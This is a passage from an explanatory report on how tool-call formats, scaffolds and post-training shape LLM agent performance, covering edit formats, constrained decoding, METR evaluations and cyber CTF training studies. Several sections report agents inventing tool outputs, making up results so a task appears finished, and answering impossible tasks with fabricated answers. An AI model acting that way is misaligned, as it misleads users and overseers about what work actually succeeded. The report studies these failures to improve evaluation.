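The scaffold runs the function and puts the result, a temperature and a note that it is sunny, in a new message under the function's name. The server also has to send back the model's earlier reasoning, because gpt-oss calls tools partway through its reasoning and continues from where it left off.

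The task does not require this format. The arguments could come before the tool's name, and a different word could mark the channel. The model uses this format because its training examples did. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly without the harmony format, and its *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* says that a wrongly formatted prompt will at least make function calling worse.

Outside companies also host gpt-oss, so an evaluator who rents the model from one of them may be measuring that company's formatting mistakes. OpenAI publishes a script of test requests to find such faults. A sound set-up should produce no invalid requests and score above 90% on both pass@k and pass^k, a stricter measure on which all *k* attempts must succeed. OpenAI describes the script as a smoke test, which can reveal major faults but can't prove that a set-up is correct.

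### Forcing a call to match its schema

Training makes a valid call likely without guaranteeing it. Constrained decoding can guarantee one. At each step the model assigns a probability *p(t)* to every token *t*. The server tracks how much of the call is complete and works out the set *A* of tokens that could continue a valid one. It then samples from

```
p'(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(s) over all s in A)   if t is in A
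p'(t) = 0                                      otherwise
```

Suppose a tool takes two fields and the model has just finished the second. The model gives a probability of 0.75 to a closing brace, 0.2 to a comma and 0.05 to everything else. A comma could only introduce a third field, which the schema doesn't allow. Only the closing brace remains in *A* (ignoring spaces), so its probability rises to 1.

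The server needs to know when to start constrained decoding, and harmony's data-type marker can serve as the signal. Anthropic offers constrained decoding as an option for each tool. Without it, according to *Strict tool use*, Claude might leave out a required field or supply the text "2" where the schema calls for the number 2.

Constrained decoding controls only the form of a call. If a booking tool requires a whole number of passengers, the grammar ensures that the model writes a whole number, but the model still has to choose the right one. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* includes a grammar for patches in which every changed line must start with a plus sign, a minus sign or a space, and the rest of the line can be anything, so a patch can satisfy the grammar and still quote a line that the file does not contain.

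### One edit in three formats

File editing shows the differences between formats well, because the model has to both identify a place in a file and supply new text. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* gives the example of a short Python program, `primes.py`, that is missing the colon at the end of a loop's first line.

OpenAI's Codex uses a patch format called apply_patch. With the default amount of surrounding text, the repair looks like this:

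```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: primes.py
@@
 def get_primes(limit):
     """Generate a list of prime numbers up to the given limit."""
     primes = []
-    for num in range(2, limit + 1)
+    for num in range(2, limit + 1):
         if is_prime(num):
             primes.append(num)
     return primes
*** End Patch
```

The model reproduces seven existing lines and follows several punctuation rules to add one character. The format has no line numbers, so the tool finds the right place by searching for the quoted lines. However, a single patch can change several places in several files.

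Anthropic's documented tool uses search-and-replace:

```
{"command": "str_replace",
 "path": "primes.py",
 "old_str": "range(2, limit + 1)",
 "new_str": "range(2, limit + 1):"}
```

This format is shorter and has less syntax to learn. The old text must match the file exactly, including indentation, and it must occur only once. If the same line appears in two functions, the model has to quote more of the surrounding text.

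Can Bölük, a security researcher, designed a third format, hashline, for his own scaffold. Whenever the model reads a file, the scaffold labels each line with its number and a short hash, a code computed from the line's content (the hashes here are made up):

```
18:4c|    primes = []
19:d7|    for num in range(2, limit + 1)
20:0b|        if is_prime(num):
```

The model can then replace line `19:d7` by giving that label and the new line, without repeating any old code. If the line has changed since the model last read it, the hash normally won't match and the scaffold will reject the edit. Two hexadecimal characters allow 256 possible hashes, so about one changed line in 256 would go undetected.

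OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* reports high success rates for two alternatives to apply_patch: a search-and-replace format from the coding tool Aider, and a similar one with XML-like tags. OpenAI points out that both avoid line numbers and quote the exact code to replace. Hashline uses line numbers and doesn't quote the code to be replaced, but its line numbers probably cause less trouble than those in an ordinary patch, because the model copies them from its input instead of counting.

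### Which formats developers train

OpenAI recommended the patch format apply_patch for GPT-4.1 because it had trained that model extensively on the format. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) states that GPT-5.1 was later post-trained on specific coding tools, and OpenAI offers apply_patch and a shell as ready-made tools for that model. For GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI (2025) advised developers to provide only a terminal and apply_patch. The Codex guide is less restrictive. It states that the newer model can reliably use separate tools for jobs such as reading files, but that custom tools may take more tuning and experimentation.

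Anthropic trains its models to edit files by search-and-replace. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the schemas the company publishes for several common tools, including a shell and a file editor, as "trained-in". The company optimised Claude on thousands of successful trajectories that used exactly these tools. It says this makes Claude call them more reliably than a custom tool that does the same job, and recover better from errors. A developer who uses the file editor doesn't supply a schema.

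The trained format can also change between generations of a model. When Anthropic introduced a new method of calling tools for Claude 3, its *Legacy tool use* warned that the old method might give poorer results.

Both companies know what went into their training, so their statements are good evidence that the preferences exist, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect is. OpenAI's most relevant figure is small. GPT-4.1 scored 2% higher on SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI passed tool descriptions through the API, as it had trained the model to expect, than when it pasted the same schemas into the prompt. Three short instructions telling the model to keep going, use tools and plan raised the score by close to 20%. OpenAI also found that GPT-4.1 wrote good patches in any format if the prompt included clear instructions and examples.

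OpenAI's built-in apply_patch tool reduced GPT-5.1's rate of failed patches by 35%. The tool accepts a patch as plain text, so the model doesn't have to escape every line break and quotation mark in the code, as it would in JSON. The tool also comes with OpenAI's own description, so avoiding escaping may not account for the whole improvement. The effect on completed tasks was probably smaller, since an agent can often correct a failed patch.

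The GPT-4.1 guide also includes the code of an apply_patch tool that OpenAI used in training, and this tool is less strict than the written rules. It first searches for the quoted lines exactly as the model wrote them. If that fails, it ignores spaces at the ends of lines, and if that fails too, it also ignores indentation. It keeps a score of these allowances, but the function that applies the patch discards it. A patch with wrongly indented context could therefore succeed in training without any warning to the model. An evaluator who built a strict tool from the written description would reject patches that OpenAI's tool accepted.

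### Sixteen models and three edit tools

*I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (Bölük, February 2026) compared three edit formats (patches, search-and-replace and hashline) on 16 models. Bölük took random files from React, a JavaScript library, and used a program to introduce small bugs, such as a swapped operator or a deleted early return. Each of the 180 tasks gave the agent the file's name and a plain-English description of the bug. The agent had three attempts at each task, each in a fresh session with tools to read, edit and write files. To pass, the final file had to match the original after automatic formatting.

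Nearly every model did worst with patches. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time and GLM-4.7's failed 46.2%. Hashline did at least as well as search-and-replace for most models, and the weakest models gained the most. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7% of tasks with patches and 68.3% with hashline. With hashline, Grok 4 Fast produced 61% fewer output tokens because it no longer kept retrying failed edits.

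A rise from 6.7% to 68.3% is much too large to be chance. The model could evidently work out most of the repairs, so nearly all its failures with patches were spurious in METR's sense. The smaller differences are less certain. Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.3% with hashline, 5.0 percentage points above its best result with an existing format. Each figure comes from 540 attempts at only 180 different tasks, so the gap is about one to two standard errors if the two sets of attempts are treated as separate samples.

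The tasks probably exaggerated the effect of the edit format. Each bug was artificial and confined to one file, and its description nearly stated the fix (one reads "Restore the missing guard clause"), so much of the remaining difficulty lay in making the edit. On a real software issue, where the agent may have to search dozens of files, fewer failures would come from the edit tool. Bölük also designed one of the three formats and maintains the scaffold he tested them in. He published the code and a report on every run, so others can check for a bias towards his own format.

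Bölük attributes the patch failures to training, saying that models from other companies "just don't speak the language." That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, and patches require more exact copying than line tags do. The success of hashline also counts against the strongest version of his explanation. He had only just invented the format, so no developer could have trained a model on it. It still matched or beat search-and-replace for most of the models, which shows that an easy format can work better than a harder one the model already knows.

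Other tests that Bölük cites support the same conclusion. In Aider's own benchmark, changing the edit format raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 26% to 59%. GPT-3.5 scored only 19% with the same format because it could not reliably write valid patches. On Diff-XYZ, a benchmark from the software company JetBrains, no format was best across models and uses. The company behind the code editor Cursor avoided the problem by training a separate 70-billion-parameter model just to merge draft edits into files.

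### Invented fields in newer Claude models

Bölük developed his scaffold from Pi, which is open source. Ronacher (2026) found in *Better Models* that two recent Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added made-up fields when calling Pi's edit tool. Older Claude models used the same tool without this error, which makes the failure harder to attribute to a weak model.

Pi's tool is a form of search-and-replace that can make several replacements in one call. The replacements go in a list, and each has two fields, `oldText` and `newText`. A faulty call looked like this:

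```
{"path": "some/file.py",
 "edits": [
   {"oldText": "text to replace",
    "newText": "replacement text",
    "requireUnique": true}]}
```

The schema has no field called `requireUnique`, so Pi rejected the call and prompted the model to retry. The invented field names varied between failures and included `matchCase`, `in_file`, `notes` and `cost`. In the calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct to the last byte, and the edit failed only because the model had added an extra field.

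The error depended heavily on the conversation history. Ronacher could not reproduce it with a fresh request to edit a file, but he could by continuing another user's long session, in which the model had already read files and diagnosed a problem. When he continued that session with Opus 4.8, about 20% of its edit calls failed. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate, and strict mode eliminated the failures.

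With an error rate of 20%, the outcome of a long run depends largely on the scaffold's rule for retries. An evaluator could easily miss the problem, because a few short test requests would have shown nothing wrong.

### How a forgiving scaffold could cause the error

Ronacher suspects that the error is a side effect of training, but only some steps of his explanation rest on direct evidence.

The starting assumption is that Anthropic post-trains its newer models in Claude Code or something very similar. Anthropic confirms that it trained Claude on the tools whose schemas it publishes, but Claude Code's edit tool uses slightly different argument names, `old_string` and `new_string` instead of the published `old_str` and `new_str`.

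Ronacher read the compressed code that Anthropic distributes for Claude Code to see how it handles faulty calls. He found that it accepts several alternative names for an argument (including `old_str`), converts values of the wrong type, repairs broken characters and silently removes unknown fields.

Suppose that reinforcement learning takes place in such a scaffold. An edit with an extra field then has the same effect as a clean one and earns the same reward. To see what this does to training, let *q* be the probability that the model adds an extra field, and let *R*(extra) and *R*(clean) be the average rewards with and without one. If *q* depends on an adjustable quantity *θ* through the usual logistic curve, the average reward *J* changes with *θ* as

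```
dJ/dθ = q · (1 − q) · (R(extra) − R(clean))
```

When the scaffold removes the extra field, the two rewards are equal and the expression is zero, so training does not push against the error, however common it is. If the scaffold rejected the call and allowed a retry, the model would use an extra turn, which might lower its reward slightly. If the scaffold ended the run, training would push strongly against the error. Even then, it would remove the last few errors slowly, because the factor *q*(1 − *q*) is small when errors are rare.

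This explains how an error could survive training, but not why it would become more common in newer models. Ronacher attributes the increase to a stronger habit that newer models acquired from more training in Claude Code. Claude Code's edit tool takes old text, new text and an optional setting called `replace_all`. A model used to this tool may have learned that an extra field can follow the old and new text. Pi's schema doesn't define such a field, so the model makes up a name for one.

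The nested list may add to the problem. As far as Ronacher can tell, Claude writes a simple text argument directly between two tags, but has to write a list of objects as JSON. The model can therefore write code without escaping it when it uses Claude Code's tool, but may have to write several hundred tokens of escaped code when it uses Pi's. The invented fields appear after that code, when the model has to either close the object or add another field.

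The hypothesis fits the position of the errors, the varying names and the absence of these errors in older models. Difficulty alone would not explain why the older models avoided them, since they faced the same nested list. The success of strict mode is little evidence either way, because constrained decoding would block an extra field whatever its cause. The hypothesis does not obviously explain the effect of removing earlier reasoning. Ronacher also reproduced the problem from only one user's records, and nobody outside Anthropic knows what else changed between the models.

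The tool used to train OpenAI's models also accepted some mistakes, but Ronacher found no similar decline in the Codex models he tried, which were all those available except GPT-5.6. Accepting mistakes during training evidently does not always produce errors of this kind. The cases are only loosely comparable, though, because OpenAI's tool ignored misplaced spaces, while Claude Code removes whole fields.

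A direct test would be to train two copies of the same starting model in scaffolds that differ only in whether they repair faulty calls, then move both copies to a third scaffold with a strict schema. If Ronacher is right, the copy trained in the scaffold that repairs calls should add more fields.

### Working around a learned format

Strict mode is the simplest remedy for Ronacher's problem, but Anthropic supports only part of the JSON Schema standard in this mode, and Ronacher reports that its API rejects overly complex tool definitions. He suspects that this is why Claude Code doesn't use strict mode. He had also been wary of constrained decoding because it can lower output quality, but this case made him more favourable to it.

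A scaffold can also give the model examples of correct calls. Anthropic's *advanced tool use* explains that a schema defines which calls are valid but can't express conventions, such as when to include an optional field. Anthropic's *Define tools* recommends adding sample inputs to the definitions of tools with nested objects.

Changing the schema has less predictable effects. Pi version 0.63.2 made the nested list the only way to specify an edit because, according to its release notes, mixing single and multiple edits had led to invalid calls. This removed one source of errors, but Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes get the nested list wrong.

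The remaining option is to give each model the format it learned in training. In *Better Models*, Willison (2026) asks whether scaffolds such as Pi should now include several edit tools and choose between them based on the model. Some scaffolds already do this. In *Codex Models in Third-Party Harnesses*, Vaughan reports that the coding scaffold OpenCode offers apply_patch to OpenAI's models and search-and-replace to Claude and others. Warp, a terminal program with a built-in agent, added apply_patch for the Codex models and renamed its search tool from `grep` to `ripgrep` to match the name in OpenAI's guide.

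Formats that look alike can be incompatible, so copying a trained format takes care. The sample patch in Vaughan's article identifies the file with two header lines from the ordinary Git patch format. OpenAI's published grammar has no rule for those lines, so a tool that enforced the grammar would reject the patch.

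## Agent behaviour learned in training

A model can write every tool call correctly and still fail as an agent. It may run the same failing command twenty times, submit a first draft without testing it, or describe the output of a command that never ran. A strict schema doesn't catch these failures because every call is valid. They come from how the model behaves between calls, and post-training shapes that behaviour as well as the format of the calls.

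The chance that an agent completes a task splits into two parts:

```
P(success) = P(calls get through) × P(success | calls get through)
```

Suppose the model's tool calls get through in 67% of runs, and it completes the task in 30% of those, for an overall success rate of 20%. A perfect parser would raise this to 30%, and any further gain would require better use of the working tools. Fixing the format can also raise the 30% completion rate a little, because rejected calls use up turns and clutter the history.

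### Habits that scaffolds rely on

Most scaffolds work well only if the model already has certain habits. A scaffold can partly make up for a missing one:

| Habit | What happens without it | What a scaffold can do |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The model stops early or waits for a reply | Tell it to continue |
| Recovery from errors | It repeats a failed action or ignores the error message | Detect repeats and ask for a different approach |
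| Checking | It submits untested work | Remind it to run tests |
| Planning | It starts before it has read what it needs | Ask for a written plan |
| Pacing | It spends the budget on one idea, or stops with most of it left | Report how much remains |
| Carrying reasoning forward | It works out the same thing again, or forgets why it ruled something out | Return earlier reasoning with the history |

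These remedies work only if the model responds to them. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, models often resubmitted answers that the scaffold had marked as wrong. A remedy also helps little if the model already has the habit it is meant to supply, as Fan and colleagues found when they gave their largest model a tool for writing plans.

Habits can also conflict. A model that never gives up will keep working on an impossible task, and may make up a result so that it appears to finish.

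### What post-training did for GPT-4

In March 2024 METR published an early measurement of how much post-training contributes to an agent. It ran several versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold, which parsed actions from plain text and offered only a shell and Python. One version was the raw base model. The others were OpenAI's first release of GPT-4 and the update of June 2023. METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold in three steps:

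- The "chat" scaffold used OpenAI's message format and function-calling syntax.
- The "all tools" scaffold added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, web browsing and vision, along with better prompts and fixes for fragile parts.
- The last scaffold had the model propose eight actions at every step and executed the best one.

The test had 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, broken servers to repair, a small web service to build, a game to copy and a machine-learning experiment. Questions and reasoning problems made up 61% of the total weight, and the two cybersecurity tasks made up 2%. METR ran each task three times in families with fewer than ten tasks. Every run had a budget of 500,000 tokens, by which point the agents had stopped improving.

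| Model | Scaffold | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model | Basic | 5 ± 2% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Basic | 30 ± 6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | All tools, best of eight actions | 38 ± 6% |

OpenAI's post-training raised the score by 26 percentage points, according to METR (the rounded scores differ by 25). METR gained about as much by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. METR's work on the scaffold added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. The ranges are 95% intervals, so if the last two scores were independent, the gain would be 8 ± 8.5 points.

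A poor scaffold could also lower the score. METR tried two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, with the same model, and both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold.

METR trained a reward model to choose among the eight actions by predicting how highly a person would rate each one. METR started with the same model that proposed the actions and fine-tuned it on 8,947 human ratings of individual actions. At each step, the reward model scored all eight candidates, and the scaffold ran the highest-scoring one. This roughly doubled the tokens used per step, because the reward model also had to process everything.

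Choosing among candidates can strengthen a habit that the model has only weakly. Suppose that, when it should run its tests, the model proposes doing so 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight independent proposals does so is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. A perfect reward model would therefore make the agent test its work about seven times as often. But if the model never proposes a test, eight candidates are no better than one. (The reward model also makes it harder to call the last 8 points a pure scaffold gain, since METR had to fine-tune a model to get them.)

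METR lists reasons its estimates might be too high. It chose tasks it expected to be neither too easy nor too hard for these agents, and for some families it first checked that an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo could solve at least one task. Both choices could exaggerate the differences between agents. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, which performed poorly even with a worked example of agent behaviour in its prompt. More work on those prompts would probably have narrowed the gap.

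Other limitations may have led METR to underestimate how much an agent can be improved. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 on work that resembled these tasks more than it resembled dangerous activities, which would leave more room for improvement on dangerous activities. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, which offered supervised fine-tuning but not full access to the model. METR also left out obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations of the tasks. It tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically after competent post-training, but still expected substantial room for improvement.

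The experiment cannot show whether better scaffolds help a post-trained model more than a base model, because METR ran the base model only in the basic scaffold. If *x* is the base model's missing score in the best scaffold, then the difference between the two scaffold gains is

```
(38 − 30) − (x − 5) = 13 − x
```

The base model was not run with the better scaffold. A score of 13 on that run would mean that the scaffold helps both models equally, a score of 5 that it helps only after post-training, and a score of 25 that it can replace much of the post-training. The run would have been awkward to arrange because the better scaffolds relied on a function-calling syntax that the base model had not learned.

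The 26 points also don't separate the effects of output format from those of other behaviour. Post-training may have taught GPT-4 to write actions the parser could read, to follow the task instructions, to persist after an error, or all of these.

### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

According to METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results*, published in February 2025, V3 was good at programming and answering questions but tended to act as a chatbot. It sometimes repeated a failing action a very large number of times, which reminded METR of a base model. It also invented outputs for functions that had returned nothing, and sometimes wrongly concluded that it had found a solution.

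METR's plain scaffold, Modular, worked well for most leading models but not for V3. V3's performance improved significantly when METR switched to Triframe. Triframe can help a model stop repeating a command, because the repeated command is rated against five others. But the same model does the rating, so it could keep choosing the command that had just failed.

METR's report contains two predictions about further training that are hard to reconcile. In the summary, METR speculates that much more elicitation, such as fine-tuning V3 as an agent, would not change the results significantly. Later, it speculates that basic post-training of this kind could significantly increase V3's abilities as an agent. The first prediction may refer only to METR's overall conclusion that V3 was no more dangerous than existing models.

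DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. In its March 2025 evaluation, METR compared R1's progress over V3 on several tests:

| Measure | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|
| Codeforces | 38 points higher |
| LiveCodeBench | 30 points higher |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 points higher |
| Aider's Polyglot benchmark | 3 points higher |
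| METR's time horizon | 35 minutes instead of 33 |

The large gains came on programming problems that a model can solve with a single program. R1 gained much less on tests that require it to edit existing files, and almost nothing on METR's agent tasks, even though METR allowed it 8 million tokens per run and had allowed V3 only 2 million. (METR's original report on V3 gave a horizon of about 30 minutes, on a slightly different set of tasks.)

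Some of R1's failures were formatting errors. METR asked for exactly one function call in each response, and R1 sometimes returned none or several. Other failures would have occurred even with a perfect parser. R1 was poor at recovering from its own mistakes and sometimes failed to fix its code over several attempts, so METR suspected that it would have done better by starting again. R1 also could not shorten its reasoning when the scaffold warned that the budget was running out.

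R1's invented tool results fall between the two groups. During its reasoning, R1 would sometimes write a function call and then continue with what the function might have returned. This is a natural continuation for a system that predicts text, but an agent has to learn to stop after the call and wait for the scaffold to return the result. METR's scaffold discarded everything after the first command, which removed some invented results. It could not prevent R1 from making up a result earlier in its reasoning and basing a command on it.

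On RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, R1 needed 16 hours to match what o1 achieved in one hour. METR thought basic post-training for agents could improve R1 significantly, but did not test this. Less than a week of work on the scaffold had already noticeably improved performance on METR's practice tasks, so the 35-minute horizon may also reflect limited elicitation.

### OpenAI's o1

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes had similar trouble when they tested an early version of OpenAI's o1 before the model's release in December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report problems with tool calls and output formatting, which they addressed by adjusting prompts and adding simple ways to recover from errors. They checked the results of practice tasks for faults, ran the full tests, then made more corrections and ran the tests again.

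Even then, the cyber results were mixed. With ten attempts per task, o1 solved 45% of Cybench, compared with 35% for the best other model. On the British institute's easier cyber tasks, it solved 79%, compared with 90% for the best other model. The two institutes warned that a version of o1 with better training in tool use might score higher on many of the tests. They also said their error bars did not account for changes to the agent's design, so the uncertainty about o1 was larger than the charts showed.

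Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that METR used a different scaffold, Triframe, for o1 than for most models because o1 seemed to struggle with tools, feedback and acting as an agent in general. With Triframe, o1 reached a time horizon of about 39 minutes. The paper gives no figure for o1 with the usual scaffold, so it does not show how much the change helped.

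Kwa and colleagues also read a random sample of failed runs by o1 and by a GPT-4 version from November 2023, and assigned each run to one category:

| Reason for failure | GPT-4, November 2023 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Gave up or submitted too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
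| Total | 31 | 32 |

Repetition nearly disappeared from o1's failures compared with those of the older model, which the paper calls GPT-4 1106, and the difference is too large to put down to chance. In half of its failures, o1 instead abandoned the task or submitted an answer without checking it. The rise in early submissions is less certain because the samples are small. o1 also solved more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones.

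The scaffold is another possible explanation, since GPT-4 ran in Modular and o1 in Triframe. Choosing among six commands may have prevented some of the repetition that o1 would have shown in a plain loop.

Studying several combinations of model and scaffold makes it easier to tell which failures come from the model. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examines 800 runs on 100 research tasks, from eight such combinations. The same patterns of failure appeared in all eight, including those with the strongest models, and the paper attributes them to the models. It did not test a scaffold designed to prevent these failures, so the result shows only that they persisted across the scaffolds it used.

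The horizons of 33 to 39 minutes are now mainly of historical interest. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and revised its estimates for many models, though most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error. OpenAI's later models need much less help from a scaffold. GPT-5.5, for example, completed AISI's range The Last Ones in some attempts with little scaffolding. METR's observations about DeepSeek likewise describe the versions it tested in early 2025, not the company's current models.

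### Recovery and refusal

METR could only suspect that missing post-training caused these failures, because it had no better-trained copy of the same model for comparison. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on a small scale. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one by supervised fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning, with similar amounts of computing power. The tasks were simple map queries and calculations in a simulated environment. Both versions became nearly perfect on tasks like those in training.

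The researchers then tested how the models handled unexpected tool responses. In one test, a tool returned a message that it was obsolete, along with the name of its replacement. The model trained by imitation often treated this message as a successful result, invented the data it had expected and continued with its original plan. The model trained by reinforcement learning usually switched to the new tool. When a tool returned an empty result with no explanation, both models did badly, and they adapted less well the longer they had been trained.

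Lv and colleagues suggest that the imitation data were too clean. Every example came from a successful run, in which each result confirmed that the previous action had worked. A model can imitate such runs without learning to read the results. But during reinforcement learning, a model that ignores an error usually fails the task and loses the reward.

In another test, a necessary tool failed and had no alternative, so the right response was to say the task was impossible. Both models usually answered anyway. The imitation-trained model did not mention the error. The other model typically acknowledged that the tool was unavailable and then made up an answer.

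Rewards for correct answers can produce this second pattern. Suppose that, after an error, the task is impossible with probability *u*, and that if it is possible, the agent has a chance *a* of answering correctly. If training never rewards a refusal, answering is never the worse choice, however small *a* is. If a correct refusal earns as much as a correct answer, refusing is better when

```
u > a / (1 + a)
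```

With *a* = 0.1, refusing is the better choice if more than one in eleven of these errors is fatal. A developer therefore has to include impossible tasks in training and reward the agent for recognising them.

To repair the imitation-trained model, Lv and colleagues replaced about 30% of its clean examples with disturbed ones. Some contained an error followed by a recovery, some contained a fatal error followed by a refusal, and some had altered tool names and descriptions. The table gives results after 800 training steps, except for the starting model:

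| Training data | Change in accuracy when feedback names a new tool (points) | Refusals after a fatal error |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | −8.5 | 12.2% |
| Clean examples | −45.3 | 0.2% |
| All three kinds of disturbance | −5.3 | 99.6% |
| Recoverable errors only | −3.2 | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors only | −36.5 | 99.2% |

Examples of recovery taught the model to recover but hardly ever to refuse, and examples of refusal did the reverse, so the two habits evidently needed separate training. The model trained on all the disturbances stayed close to its normal accuracy on the recoverable tasks, so it was not simply refusing everything.

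The starting model's small loss of accuracy is harder to interpret, because a model that scores lower on undisturbed tasks has less accuracy to lose. Its refusal rate is clearer evidence that more agent training does not always produce a better agent. The starting model already sometimes refused, and fine-tuning on clean examples almost eliminated this behaviour.

The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model on artificial tasks, while large commercial models train on far more varied data. It is still useful evidence about the causal effect of training, because the starting model and the tests stayed the same while the training changed.

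### Reasoning kept from earlier turns

A reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before each tool call. On the next turn, the scaffold can return either that reasoning along with the call and its result, or only the call and its result. Without the earlier reasoning, the context may show that the model abandoned an approach but not why, and the model may try the same approach again.

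Keeping the model's reasoning fills the context window sooner. If each step produces 2,000 tokens of reasoning and 500 tokens of tool calls and results, a 128,000-token window fills after about 51 steps when the scaffold keeps everything, and after 256 when it discards the reasoning. On a long task, a full window may therefore hurt performance more than missing reasoning would.

Whether it is better to keep or remove earlier reasoning also seems to depend on the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss needs its earlier reasoning back after each tool call. For R1, METR removed earlier reasoning from the history because it was so long. Performance on the practice tasks improved, but METR had also changed how the scaffold handled commands, so it is unclear whether the shorter history helped. Ronacher found that Claude Opus 4.8 made fewer malformed edits without the earlier reasoning, but this result concerns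 format and is little evidence about whether the model solved more tasks.

An evaluator could isolate the effect of keeping a model's earlier reasoning by running the same model on the same tasks with and without it, in a context window large enough for both conditions. If the evaluator knows how the developer handled reasoning during training, doing the same is a sensible default, but they would still need this test to measure how much a different choice lowers performance.

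### Training on cyber trajectories

Two experiments on cyber tasks measured the effect of agent training while keeping the scaffold fixed. Both started from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models and used EnIGMA+, a scaffold that gives the model a shell, a file editor, a debugger, a decompiler and a way to interact with remote servers. Each run could last up to 40 turns.

In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) produced training trajectories without running any real challenges. They collected 6,188 write-ups by competitors explaining how they had solved CTF challenges. One copy of DeepSeek-V3 then played the competitor, and another played the computer. The second copy had the write-up, made up plausible outputs for each command and gave small hints when the first was stuck. Filtering left 9,464 trajectories.

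To build certain habits into these examples, the researchers instructed the player to explore the files first, make several plans, reflect on errors and deliberately make some mistakes, so that the trajectories would include recoveries. An earlier approach, in which a model wrote a whole trajectory at once, had produced runs that were too smooth.

For their second experiment, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, built 658 working challenges and let two models attempt them. They kept only 486 successful trajectories. The fine-tuned models then attempted 323 challenges from three benchmarks, with these results for the 32-billion-parameter version:

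| Benchmark | Qwen3-32B | After Cyber-Zero | After CTF-Dojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (91 tasks) | 65.9% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench (192 tasks) | 4.7% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| Cybench (40 tasks) | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| All 323 tasks | 22.0% | 33.4% | 31.9% |

The model solved 71 tasks before this training, 108 after training on one set of trajectories, and 103 after training on the other. The scaffold was the same throughout, so the gain came from training. On Cybench alone, the number solved rose from two to seven, which is too few tasks for a precise estimate.

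Extra attempts did not make up for a lack of Cyber-Zero training. On NYU CTF Bench, the 14-billion-parameter model without it solved 3.0% of tasks with two attempts, while the trained version solved 7.7% with one. The trained version stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to five.

It is less clear what the models learned. The training trajectories followed the conventions of the test scaffold, and the Cyber-Zero filter required exactly one command in each response, so some of the gain may come from fewer format errors. Zhuo and colleagues report that the trained agents coped better with messy output and got stuck less often, which suggests a change in behaviour. The models may also have learned new hacking techniques from the write-ups.

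The amount of data needed for a gain is weak evidence of what the model learned. In the CTF-Dojo experiment, training on 100 trajectories did not improve the 14-billion-parameter model's score (19.8%, compared with 20.1% before training), but training on the full set of 486 raised it to 25.7%. A model can often learn a simple format from a few examples, so a gain that appears only with more data probably comes partly from something else. One could separate the effects of format and habits properly by training a second copy of the model on trajectories that use the right format but show poor habits.

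Training on a different kind of agent task could make a model worse at cyber tasks. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned to repair software, solved 12.7% of them, while an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size solved 23.2%. The smaller SWE-agent-LM-7B solved none, and its transcripts showed it failing to follow basic instructions. After Cyber-Zero training, the two SWE-agent-LM models reached 26.3% and 16.7%, so their low starting scores were not a fixed limit on what they could do. Zhuo and colleagues attribute those low scores to overfitting to software tasks, but the cyber tests also came with additional tools and new instructions, so the unfamiliar scaffold may have contributed.

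## Moving a trained model to a different scaffold

SWE-agent-LM-32B did poorly on Zhuo and colleagues' cyber tasks, but both the tasks and the scaffold differed from those in its training. To isolate the scaffold's effect, researchers can train a model in one scaffold and then test it on the same tasks in several. The model should keep its advantage in all of them if it has learned to repair software in general, but lose some or all of it outside the training scaffold if it has mainly learned to work in that one.

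### The interaction between training and scaffold

Let S(m, A) be the success rate of model *m* in scaffold A. The gain from training, measured in A, is

```
gain(A) = S(trained, A) − S(start, A)
```

and the interaction between the training and the two scaffolds is

```
interaction(A, B) = gain(A) − gain(B)
```

An interaction of zero means that the training helped equally in both scaffolds, even if the scores differ. Calculating the interaction requires the starting and trained models' scores in both scaffolds, but many papers give only the trained model's two scores. The difference between those two also includes whatever made scaffold B harder for the starting model.

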